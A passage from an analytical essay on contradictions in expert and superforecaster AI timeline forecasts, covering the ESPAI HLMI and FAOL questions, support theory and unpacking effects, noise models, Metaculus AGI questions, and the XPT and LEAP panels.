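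The tests that involve occupations need no curve fitting, because each person answered every question in the same framing. People given fixed years estimated the chances of automating surgeons and of FAOL by the same three dates. Since FAOL includes surgeons, anyone who gave surgeons a 40% chance within 50 years and FAOL a 50% chance contradicted themselves. People given fixed probabilities contradicted themselves if, at any of the three probabilities, they gave an earlier date for FAOL than for surgeons.

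The respondent's own "last job" should give the strictest version of this test, because it is usually the latest of the five jobs. FAOL should not come before that job, but it may come later, because the survey asked for a job "among" the final ones and another job may take longer. People who are unsure which of several jobs will be last should still give FAOL a lower probability than any one of those jobs, since all of them have to be automatable.

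A low count of contradictions in these tests would show that respondents answered consistently when the questions followed each other directly, but not that they would have given consistent answers about HLMI and FAOL, since none of them were asked about both.

The comparison between HLMI and single tasks is closer to the main problem. Every respondent was supposed to estimate when AI would achieve four tasks, as well as answer about HLMI or FAOL. AI Impacts states that, apart from the framing, the random choices at different stages were independent of one another. So of the roughly 250 people who estimated when AI would prove publishable mathematical theorems, about 150 should also have estimated when HLMI would arrive. Their answers to the two questions can be compared directly for the first two fixed years and all three fixed probabilities.

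Giving HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years but the theorems, which HLMI includes, only 30% would be hard to defend, although the disruption clause could justify a difference of a few points. Because the average dates are so close, many individuals could put the two events in the wrong order. The test would also avoid the word "occupation" and the series of questions about jobs, both of which complicate the comparison with FAOL.

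## Can the psychology of parts and wholes explain the contradictions?

If at least a third of researchers would give incompatible answers about HLMI and FAOL, or take them for different events, the cause is probably a habit of thought that many people share. It could be one that psychologists have studied, the tendency to think something more likely when a question names the ways it could happen. Before ESPAI respondents estimate when every job will be automatable, they consider several particular jobs, any of which could keep full automation from arriving.

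### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave an account of this habit in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

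P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Suppose the owner of the house under renovation gives a 30% chance that it won't be finished by the end of June. Her sister then asks how likely it is that the plumber lets her down, the tiles arrive late, or something else delays the work past June. The owner now says 50%. Her sister asked about the same event but unpacked it by naming some of the ways it could happen. This may have reminded the owner of problems she had forgotten, or made familiar ones more vivid.

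If A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, the theory can be written as

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The first inequality is the effect of unpacking. The second comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 revision of the theory, *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*. People give less support to two possibilities named together than the total they give when judging each one separately. Subadditivity means judging a whole less probable than the sum of its separately judged parts.

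Unpacking A raises the probability of A, and unpacking the alternative B lowers it, because s(B) is in the denominator. *Support Theory* reports experimental evidence for both effects. The formula also implies that the probabilities people give to an event and to its opposite add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found sums both above and below 100%, so the formula is an approximation. But the argument about AI forecasts depends mainly on the two unpacking effects.

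### Mechanics and physicians

The classic demonstration, *Fault Trees* (1978), predates the theory. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why cars fail to start. One group divided the failures among six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh category, "all other problems". Another group got the same list without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so failures with those causes now belonged under "all other problems". The first group attributed 46.8% of failures to those three causes and "all other problems" combined, while the second group attributed only 14.0% to its enlarged "all other problems" category.

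Knowing the subject didn't prevent the mistake. Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had an average of fifteen years' experience. The mechanics gave about 22% to causes missing from the short list, such as ignition faults, compared with 44% when the list spelled those causes out.

Doctors do something similar. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to doctors at Stanford. Those who got a list of two diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Others got the same two diagnoses and three more, and their answers for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%.

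A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a question about timelines. Physicians in Tel Aviv read about one hospital patient, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than ten. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%.

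### From "every job" to "some job remains"

These results imply that asking about particular jobs should lower the probability of FAOL. Full automation requires every job to be automatable, including truck driving and surgery, so naming surgeons names a requirement for it rather than a way it could happen. But there are many ways some job could remain, since machines might be unable to replace surgeons, or AI researchers, or priests. Asking about particular jobs therefore unpacks "some job remains", which should make that outcome seem more likely.

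For example, suppose a researcher gives full automation by a certain year a support of 4 and "some job remains" a support of 6. Her probability of full automation is then 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. If thinking about surgeons and AI researchers raises her support for "some job remains" to 16, her probability falls to 4 / (4 + 16), or 20%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that "thinking through specific examples" shifted respondents' overall expectations, but they did not test it. The known effects of unpacking seem large enough to matter. Under support theory, the odds of "some job remains" (its probability divided by the probability of full automation) equal the ratio of the two supports. The table uses odds to compare the published experiments with the ESPAI respondents who received fixed years.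 For the survey, it treats HLMI as the packed version of FAOL.

| Judgment | Packed | Unpacked | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other causes of a car not starting (first experiment) | 14.0% | 46.8% | 5.4 |
| Other causes of a car not starting (mechanics) | 22% | 44% | 2.8 |
| Other diagnoses (physicians) | 50% | 69% | 2.2 |
| Machines still can't do everything in 10 years (HLMI, then FAOL) | 81.7% | 94.0% | 3.5 |
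| Machines still can't do everything in 20 years (HLMI, then FAOL) | 65.3% | 87.7% | 3.8 |

The survey's gap is well within the range that unpacking has produced elsewhere. But this comparison makes the theory look better supported than it is, because the experimenters added up separate answers for each part, while ESPAI respondents gave one answer for all jobs after considering five. The second inequality above implies that a single answer should move less than a sum. Thinking about two of the five jobs, truck driver and retail salesperson, also gives respondents little reason to expect that some job will remain.

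Naming less typical examples can even have the opposite effect. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) asked some people to judge the probability of death from disease, and others that of death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. Mentioning these less typical causes lowered the judged probability, while mentioning typical ones such as heart disease made little difference. People seem to judge a category by the examples they are given, and adding "or any other" does not fully correct this.

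A respondent who has just thought about truck drivers and shop assistants might therefore become less confident that any job will remain. Thinking about surgeons, AI researchers and the respondent's own candidate for the last job should have the opposite effect, and probably a stronger one, since respondents choose that candidate because it seems hard to automate. Support theory and the findings of Sloman and his colleagues together don't settle the size of the overall effect or, strictly, its direction. An experiment could settle both by asking one random group about truck drivers and salespeople before FAOL, another about surgeons and AI researchers, and a third about no jobs at all.

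The survey contains one accidental test of parts and wholes. The question about extinction from losing control of AI covers only part of what the plain extinction question covers, yet it had the higher median in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2023 means that differ in the same direction, at 19.4% for the part and 16.2% for the whole. Support theory allows this, because its inequalities don't require a whole to have more support than each of its parts. The result is modest evidence that naming a mechanism affects AI researchers' answers too, but it doesn't show that naming jobs affects their answers about FAOL.

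### Did easy tasks make HLMI seem closer?

The HLMI forecasts could have been affected as well. Respondents estimate dates for four tasks from a long list, and in 2023 they expected AI to be able to do most of the listed tasks within ten years. Someone who has just thought about folding laundry and writing a pop song may take "every task" to mean only tasks like those, and so expect HLMI early.

In 2022, seeing the tasks could not have affected respondents' HLMI dates, because AI Impacts asked about HLMI in the first of the questionnaire's seven parts and about the tasks in the fifth. Yet the gap between HLMI and FAOL was 104 years in that wave, wider than in 2016 or 2023. The job questions came immediately before FAOL, as they did in 2023, so unpacking could still have made the FAOL date later.

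AI Impacts changed "the order and flow of the questions" in 2023, so the tasks may have come first that year. If they did, the new order could be part of why the HLMI date moved thirteen years closer. Grace and colleagues report that the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, which makes the large change in HLMI look slightly suspicious.

The FAOL forecasts are evidence against an effect of question order. From 2022 to 2023, the wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. If the survey was reordered, FAOL respondents would also have seen the tasks earlier, but they still considered five jobs just before the FAOL question, so easy tasks should have affected them less. The nearly equal falls suggest that both groups had become more optimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to question order.

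The random assignment of tasks allows a direct test. If examples influence the HLMI answers, people who received harder tasks should give later HLMI dates. The analyst should measure difficulty by the published date for each task, not by the respondent's own answer, because someone optimistic about AI will give early dates for everything.

Six of the 39 tasks were forecast to be more than ten years away, among them wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper and proving publishable theorems. If every task was equally likely to be chosen, about half the respondents received at least one of the six. The 837 people who gave HLMI probabilities for fixed years would then split into two groups of roughly 420, enough to detect a difference of four or five percentage points. The 2022 answers provide a check, because the task questions came after the HLMI questions that year and should not have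 affected the HLMI answers.

Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison, and nobody else appears to have published it, although the anonymized answers are available. A positive result would show that the examples shape what respondents take "every task" to mean. It would also make it more plausible that the job questions affect FAOL forecasts. Researchers can't test this with the same data because everyone asked about FAOL received the same four named jobs.

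Respondents' comments might also help, since the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire had optional boxes where people could explain how they interpreted the questions and which considerations mattered. If FAOL respondents wrote about particular jobs while HLMI respondents wrote about general progress in AI, that would support the unpacking account, though people who fill in optional boxes may not be typical.

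### Coherent beliefs with noisy answers

Some psychologists think that subadditivity and similar mistakes come from random error instead. They think people's underlying beliefs obey the rules of probability, but the error makes their answers break those rules.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit the description. They misread each case with some probability d, which is less than one half. If the true proportion is p, a person correctly counts p(1 − d) of the cases and wrongly counts another (1 − p)d. The average answer is the sum of these:

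average answer = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d at 10%, a belief of 0% becomes an average answer of 10%, 30% becomes 34%, 50% stays the same, and 90% becomes 82%. The errors are random, but on average they pull answers towards 50%, because an answer near 0% or 100% has more room to move inwards than outwards.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (2020), by Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater, derives the same straight line from different assumptions. They suggest that people imagine a few cases, read each one correctly, and then move their estimate towards 50% because such a small sample is unreliable. A researcher who imagines ten futures and finds HLMI in none of them might answer 8% instead of zero.

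Both models can produce subadditivity without any effect of wording. If n possibilities cover every outcome without overlap, the average answers add up to 1 + (n − 2)d, where d is the error rate. With an error rate of 10%, the answers add up to 100% for two possibilities and 120% for four. The Tel Aviv physicians' 164% would require an error rate of 32%. But at that rate no average answer could be below 32%, and the physicians gave 14% to dying in hospital. A single error rate therefore can't explain their answers, though it might explain part of the excess.

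Noise explains the HLMI and FAOL answers even less well. If HLMI entails FAOL, a coherent researcher believes that FAOL is at least as probable by any date. Applying the same error rate to both beliefs shrinks the difference between them but never reverses it. Random error would therefore leave the average FAOL answer at or above the average HLMI answer. In the survey, the average FAOL answer was 22 points lower at twenty years.

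Correcting for noise would make the contradiction larger. With an error rate of 5%, the averages of 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL would come from underlying beliefs of about 33% and 8%, which are 25 points apart instead of 22. The FAOL group's error rate can't be much higher than 5%, because its average answer for ten years was only 6.0%.

The explanation still fails if one question produced noisier answers than the other. People may make more errors when a description is as complicated as one covering every occupation, but extra noise would raise a low FAOL probability towards 50%, which would narrow the gap with HLMI. Extra noise in the HLMI answers could widen the gap, but it couldn't turn an average belief of 25% or less, which the FAOL answers imply for fifty years, into the 54.6% that respondents gave HLMI for forty years, because this kind of noise doesn't move an average from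 one side of 50% to the other. For the same reason, it can't change the date at which an average belief reaches 50%, so it doesn't explain why asking respondents for probabilities produced a later HLMI date than asking them for years.

The extinction answers are easier to explain this way. If the longer description of losing control led to more errors, those errors would raise a low estimate, and the part could get a higher probability than the whole. Costello and Watts explain the Linda problem similarly. Their experiments, like those of Zhu and his colleagues, used everyday subjects such as the weather. Nobody seems to have fitted either model to forecasts about AI.

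Noise matters more when someone counts contradictions within individuals. Suppose a researcher believes that HLMI and FAOL are equally likely by 2043. If her two answers contain independent errors, each will get the higher probability in about half the cases where the answers differ. A survey of such researchers would find many contradictions, even though no researcher held contradictory beliefs. The count therefore needs a baseline. A survey could get one by asking the same people the HLMI question twice, some weeks apart, and measuring how much their answers changed.

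## Do forecasting platforms and superforecasters contradict themselves less?

ESPAI respondents answer a questionnaire once, and nobody scores their answers. Contradictions should be rarer on forecasting platforms and in tournaments, where forecasters get feedback and scores, return to the same questions, and work from detailed rules about what counts as the event. In a prediction market, they can also profit from each other's contradictions.

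### What should keep forecasts consistent

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, gives users points and a track record, and encourages them to revise their predictions when they learn something new. These incentives are weak for AGI, because someone who expects it in the 2040s will wait decades for a final score. Metaculus also scores each question separately, so a user may never notice that two of her forecasts contradict each other unless somebody runs an automated consistency check.

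Precise rules remove the kind of doubt that exists in the survey about what "task" and "occupation" mean, so different people forecast the same event. But a forecaster can still answer questions about two events without comparing them.

Markets have a stronger mechanism for reducing contradictions, because traders can profit from them. Suppose traders could buy contracts on HLMI and FAOL at prices matching the average probabilities from the 2023 survey. A contract that pays $1 if FAOL arrives within 20 years would cost 12.3 cents. Respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance of arriving in that time, so a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't would cost 65.3 cents. A trader who thinks HLMI entails FAOL can buy both for 77.6 cents. If HLMI hasn't arrived after 20 years, the second contract pays. If it has, and she is right about the entailment, FAOL has arrived too and the first contract pays. She therefore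 gets at least $1 in either case, and her purchases push the two prices towards consistency.

But she has to wait 20 years for a gain of 22.4 cents, a return of about 1.3% a year. Many savings accounts pay more. She also risks losing her whole stake if the judges decide that HLMI has arrived and FAOL has not. A contradiction as large as the survey's could therefore survive in a market. Trading is best at removing contradictions when the contracts settle soon and their rules leave no doubt that one outcome entails the other.

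The available evidence from AI markets comes from one small play-money market, which is too little to show whether trading removes contradictions between AI forecasts. That market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies a Metaculus question and had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036. Metaculus reports an earlier median for the same question. The two figures are consistent because a small chance of a very late date pulls the expected year later than the median.

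Platforms also share a weakness with the survey. The date a platform publishes is the median of many people's forecasts, but the same people don't all forecast every question or update their forecasts at the same time.

### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set by a user of the site (Anthony, 2020). The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020).

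An early version of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
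- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person could easily do each of these tasks, according to the question. The tasks in the strong question need only be ones that "at least some humans" can do. One is a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio. Another requires a robot that can assemble a detailed model car.

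The weak milestone should come first, though this isn't logically guaranteed. The strong question leaves out the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so a system could pass all the harder tests without anyone having trained it on that game. Still, a forecaster would need an unusual reason to give the strong milestone the earlier date.

| Date | Weak question | Strong question | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
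| By February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 4.8 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | No figure | |
| 20 October 2025 | 9 May 2027 | October 2033 | 6.4 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 |

The order is right every time. In July 2026 it was also right at the dates by which Metaculus forecasters saw a 25% chance (September 2026 and March 2028) and a 75% chance (November 2029 and October 2036). However, this test is easy to pass because the site lists the two questions next to each other, and the words "weakly general" and "general" show which should come first, unlike "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor".

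The changes in these dates are harder to explain. Between February and 20 October 2025, the weak date on Metaculus moved five months earlier while the strong date moved fourteen months later. Different news could have caused this, such as good results for language models and bad ones for robots. But by the end of October both dates had reversed direction, with the weak one moving five months later and the strong one four months earlier. These reversals were small changes in probability, about three percentage points for the weak question and two for the strong one. A few active users could cause changes of that size.

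Over the next nine months the strong date moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the weak date moved only six weeks. That small change doesn't mean forecasters forgot the weak question, because without other news its date should have moved later as time passed and the milestone didn't arrive. On 20 October 2025, forecasters gave the weak milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 26 January 2026 and a 50% chance by 9 May 2027. A straight line between those points gives about a 35% chance by 26 July 2026. The milestone had not arrived by then, so a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have dropped that 35% and scaled the remaining 65% up to 100%. Her new median would be the date when the old forecast reached 67.5% (35 + 32.5), around the middle of 2029.

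The median on Metaculus was September 2027, nearly two years earlier than that. So forecasters had become more optimistic about both milestones by similar amounts. The same effect explains how forecasters could keep giving a 25% chance of weak AGI within a few months. In August 2025, Metaculus showed the date for that 25% chance as 9 January 2026, and the date kept moving later as the months passed.

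In late October 2025, 332 forecasters answering a third question estimated that the first superintelligent AI would follow weak AGI by 32.8 months. Adding that to October 2027, the forecast date for weak AGI, gives July 2030, three years before the date for the first general AI. Medians don't add up so simply, because the forecasters put a quarter of the probability on a gap of more than 135 months. If the wait for weak AGI and the wait from there to superintelligence were independent, the median for superintelligence would be roughly 2033. If whatever makes one wait short also makes the other short, which seems likely, the median would fall between 2030 and 2033. Metaculus forecasters as a group may therefore expect superintelligence slightly before general AI. That is odd unless they think a superintelligence might be unable to assemble a model car, which the general AI question requires.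 The 332 people may also just have been more optimistic than the 1,800 who answered the general AI question.

### Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

Superforecasters built their records mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited 80 of them and 89 experts to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Participants worked in teams for four months and could win prizes for their written reasoning. On questions that would not be settled for decades, the institute rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

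After the tournament, participants filled in a survey, this time alone and without rewards. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the median answers to two questions that both asked for the chance that the world economy would, in some year, be more than 15% larger than in any earlier year.

| Group | Respondents | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.75% | 3% |
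| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only | 23 | 15% | 5% |

The chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070, yet all three groups gave a lower figure. The ESPAI analysts discarded falling probabilities like this as errors. The drop is better evidence of contradiction than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the two questions clearly describe the same event. If the same people answered both, as the matching numbers suggest, at least one person in each group must have contradicted themselves. The median could not have fallen if everyone's figure for 2100 had been at least as high as their figure for 2070. The medians don't show how many more people contradicted themselves, if any.

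The 2070 question used the term "transformative AI", while the 2100 question only described the growth. Naming AI may have reminded people of a way the growth could happen, as in the experiments on unpacking. The tournament gives a little evidence that more thought helps. Ten of the experts had given a median of 16.9% there for growth by 2100, which is consistent with 16% by 2070. The superforecasters' tournament answer was 2.75%, so their contradiction remained.

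The survey also asked whether people agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed, but only 26% had given AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. Among experts, the shares were 61% and 36%. At least 12% of superforecasters and 25% of experts therefore agreed that AGI would arrive by 2072 after giving it less than an even chance by 2070, a difference that two extra years can't explain. People may "agree" with a statement they find plausible rather than probable, or they may have had a weaker kind of AGI in mind than the 2070 question described, which was cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or AI that could transform the world as profoundly.

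### Dates that follow from the same people's other forecasts

The tournament also allows direct forecasts to be compared with a date calculated from other answers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had built a model that gives the probability that someone can afford to train transformative AI by a given year. It starts with an estimate of how much computation the training would take using 2020 methods, then projects how fast the price of computation will fall, how much more developers will spend, and how much better algorithms will reduce the computation needed.

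Superforecasters had predicted versions of the last three quantities. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into the model and kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. Cotra's figure for both was 2.5 years. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms.

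| Superforecasters' median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough computation is affordable (from the model) | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists | 1% | 21% | | 75% |
| AGI exists | | | 13% | |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year | | | 3.75% | 3% |

The model's median is about 2090. Hadshar's post on timelines lists 2080, but the percentages in the table fit 2090 better. When asked directly, the same group gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, about a ninth of the model's probability.

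This would be a contradiction only if the superforecasters accepted the model, and Hadshar thinks it unlikely that they would. Someone can expect cheap computation and still doubt that anyone will know how to turn it into transformative AI. Cotra also defined transformative AI differently, as having an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution, which needn't involve 15% growth in a single year. So the superforecasters' forecasts don't necessarily conflict, and the implied date shows how much they must disagree with the rest of Cotra's model.

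The row about Bostrom is a better comparison. A straight line between 21% and 75% gives about 42% for 2070, roughly three times the 13% for AGI itself. Bostrom could accept a weaker system as AGI than the survey's definition allows, and only about 30 superforecasters answered the question about him. But a reader looking for the superforecasters' AGI date could find almost any date in these answers. The superforecasters also expected "advanced AI" by 2060, although Hadshar ranks its definition between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty, and the Metaculus dates at the time were 2028 and 2040.

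Some of the forecasters' inputs were out of date when they gave them. According to Hadshar, some participants relied on old data and unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, a figure that developers had passed by 2023. The first mistake is the one ESPAI respondents made about poker, and these forecasters made it despite months of discussion.

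Part of the reason may be that participants had too much to do. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, as saying the effort was "spread too thinly over 59 questions". Discussion did bring the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI closer together, and their spread shrank by 38% during the tournament. But forecasters who agree with their teammates on every question can still contradict themselves.

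### A share of a panel reported as a probability

The institute, which also ran the odds-format experiment on the public, now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that includes more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results, one of which soon led to a dispute.

Panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

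Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Let p be the chance that progress really is rapid, a the share of panelists who would say so if it were, and b the share who would say so if it were not. The share of votes to expect is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to see it even if it doesn't. She should then predict that 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, of the panel will say it happened. If another panelist has the same opinion of the panel but answers 23%, she must think the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%. The share a panelist predicts equals the probability she assigns only if she expects the whole panel to vote together and get it right.

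The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about a future vote, saying that it lets them score the answers and that there may be no other way to settle which scenario came true. That aim is sensible, but it made the question hard to answer, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had given a probability by mistake. If others did too, the 23% mixes probabilities with predicted vote shares.

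### Does 23% by 2030 fit with AGI in 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

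The institute's own heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, leaving out the condition that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that condition an 80% chance of being met and, if it is, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall probability for 2050 is 40%. On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% overall. Their overall probability therefore reaches 50% around 2057.

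By the same arithmetic, the experts gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. This is compatible with their 23% for the rapid scenario by 2030, although the original report's wording could easily have been taken as proof that they thought AGI more likely by 2030 than by 2039. The 23% is an expected share of votes, and their probability for the scenario could have been much lower. The rapid scenario also doesn't amount to AGI, because it only had to match reality better than the other two, while AGI requires success in every non-physical occupation.

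Two other answers from that wave, both about AI time horizons, are stranger. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. The horizon would therefore slightly more than double in eight months, then take at least three years to do so again. The two answers don't violate any rule of probability, but few people would deliberately forecast such a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' dates imply a milder one, with 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028.

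LEAP also repeats questions, which gives some idea of how stable individual answers are. The panel rated AI's expected impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-level scale of technologies. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, average ratings rose. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than that, and 11% moved down by more than that. Some of those 11% may have had good reasons to lower their ratings, but others probably just answered differently on a different day.

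Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. These forecasts were consistent, since the later one was higher, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

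### How far the comparison reaches

No published study appears to have asked machine-learning researchers and superforecasters the same logically linked AI questions and counted each group's contradictions. METR (2025) came close in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters answered the same questions about how AI would speed up research and affect society under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to compare rates of contradiction, and AI forecasting specialists are not typical of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

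LEAP gives its experts and superforecasters the same questions, but its results are hard to compare with ESPAI's because the two surveys use different groups and definitions. For example, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. ESPAI respondents in 2023 put a similar milestone at 2050, but they had to imagine a machine working without human help.

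The two growth questions from the 2022 tournament are the closest thing to a direct test. The superforecasters' median was a fifth lower for 2100 than for 2070, and the AI experts' was two-thirds lower. This may mean that superforecasters contradict themselves less, but there were only 23 AI experts, and answers of 3 or 4% have little room to fall. It is also unclear whether these experts resemble ESPAI respondents, since McCluskey noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the tournament's short-range questions. A count of how many people in each group gave a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070 would be more informative than the medians, and the institute could make it from the answers it already has.

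## Which questionnaires reveal contradictions or reduce them?

A survey can count the people who contradict themselves only if it asks the same person two linked questions. It can also point out the contradiction and ask the respondent to reconsider, in order to get a better forecast. These aims conflict because corrected answers no longer show what the respondent originally thought.

### Exposing contradictions

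ESPAI randomly assigns question wordings to respondents to measure the effect of framing without drawing their attention to it, and AI Impacts has kept every version since the early waves for that reason. But this method can't show whether any individual respondent's answers contradict each other.

Asking one person both questions shows whether that person contradicts themselves, but they may notice the link and adjust their second answer. A survey can make the link harder to spot by putting the questions several pages apart, or by using a link that takes some arithmetic to see. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economic effects of AI, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, asked for the unemployment rate and for the shares of the labor force in white-collar, blue-collar and service work. Together these cannot exceed 100%, but few people would add them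 up unprompted.

Repeating a question shows how much answers vary by chance. The economic survey did this by accident. Each participant ranked the occupations in ten lists by expected job growth, and two of the lists contained the same occupation twice. The researchers kept one copy if the person had treated both alike and otherwise dropped both. They did not report how often people treated the two copies differently, which would have been a useful measure of chance variation within a single sitting.

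### Clearer questions

The simplest way to reduce contradictions is to define the event better. The HLMI question could define a task as anything people are paid to do, including choosing what to work on and keeping a project going for years. That would rule out the narrow reading of "task" if respondents read the definition. They may not, since the easier definition in the 2019 survey had no visible effect on the forecast dates.

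A new definition would also make the results harder to compare with earlier waves. AI Impacts could avoid the problem by giving the new definition to a random quarter of respondents and the old one to everyone else.

The team also tests its questions by having people take the survey while explaining aloud how they interpret each question and work out an answer. This can uncover misreadings that can't be seen in the numbers alone. But someone who sees only the HLMI question or only the FAOL question can give a sensible account of it. To find the conflict, the interviewer has to ask both and then ask what work would be left once machines could do every task.

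### Showing people what their answers imply

The ESPAI analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers after the survey. They could instead show each person the curve during the survey and let them revise their answers. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 16% chance within 10 years, 29% within 20 and 50% within 40. The simplest gamma curve fits these numbers and reaches 90% after about 133 years. The median respondent given fixed probabilities put the 90% point at 50 years. On seeing the curve, the first respondent may find 133 years far too long and raise her original probabilities, or she may decide that 133 years is what she believes.

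The 133-year figure comes partly from the curve, because she said nothing about any date after 40 years and another curve through the same points would give a different figure. An anxious respondent might accept whatever the screen shows. It would be safer to ask her directly when she would put the chance at 90%, and then show her both sets of answers together.

### The checks in the economic survey

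The economic survey went much further than ESPAI in looking for contradictions and asking people to fix them. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They forecast outcomes such as economic growth for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They also gave a probability for each scenario.

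The researchers ran seven checks on the median forecasts.

| Check | What triggered it | Would it be a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | The overall forecast was very far from the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities | Usually |
| Range | The overall forecast was higher or lower than all three scenario forecasts | Yes |
| Order | The forecasts did not rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress | No |
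| Direction | AI progress had the opposite effect to the one more than 85% of participants expected | No |
| Two dates | AI progress had opposite effects in 2030 and 2050 | No |
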